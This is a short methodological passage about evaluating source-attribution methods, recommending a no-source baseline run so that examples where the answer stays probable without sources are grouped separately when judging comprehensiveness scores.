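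For real documents, the researcher can also run the model on the question with every source removed and report the answer's score beside the others. If the answer is almost as probable without the sources, low comprehensiveness is weak evidence about the attribution method, and the example belongs in a separate group.
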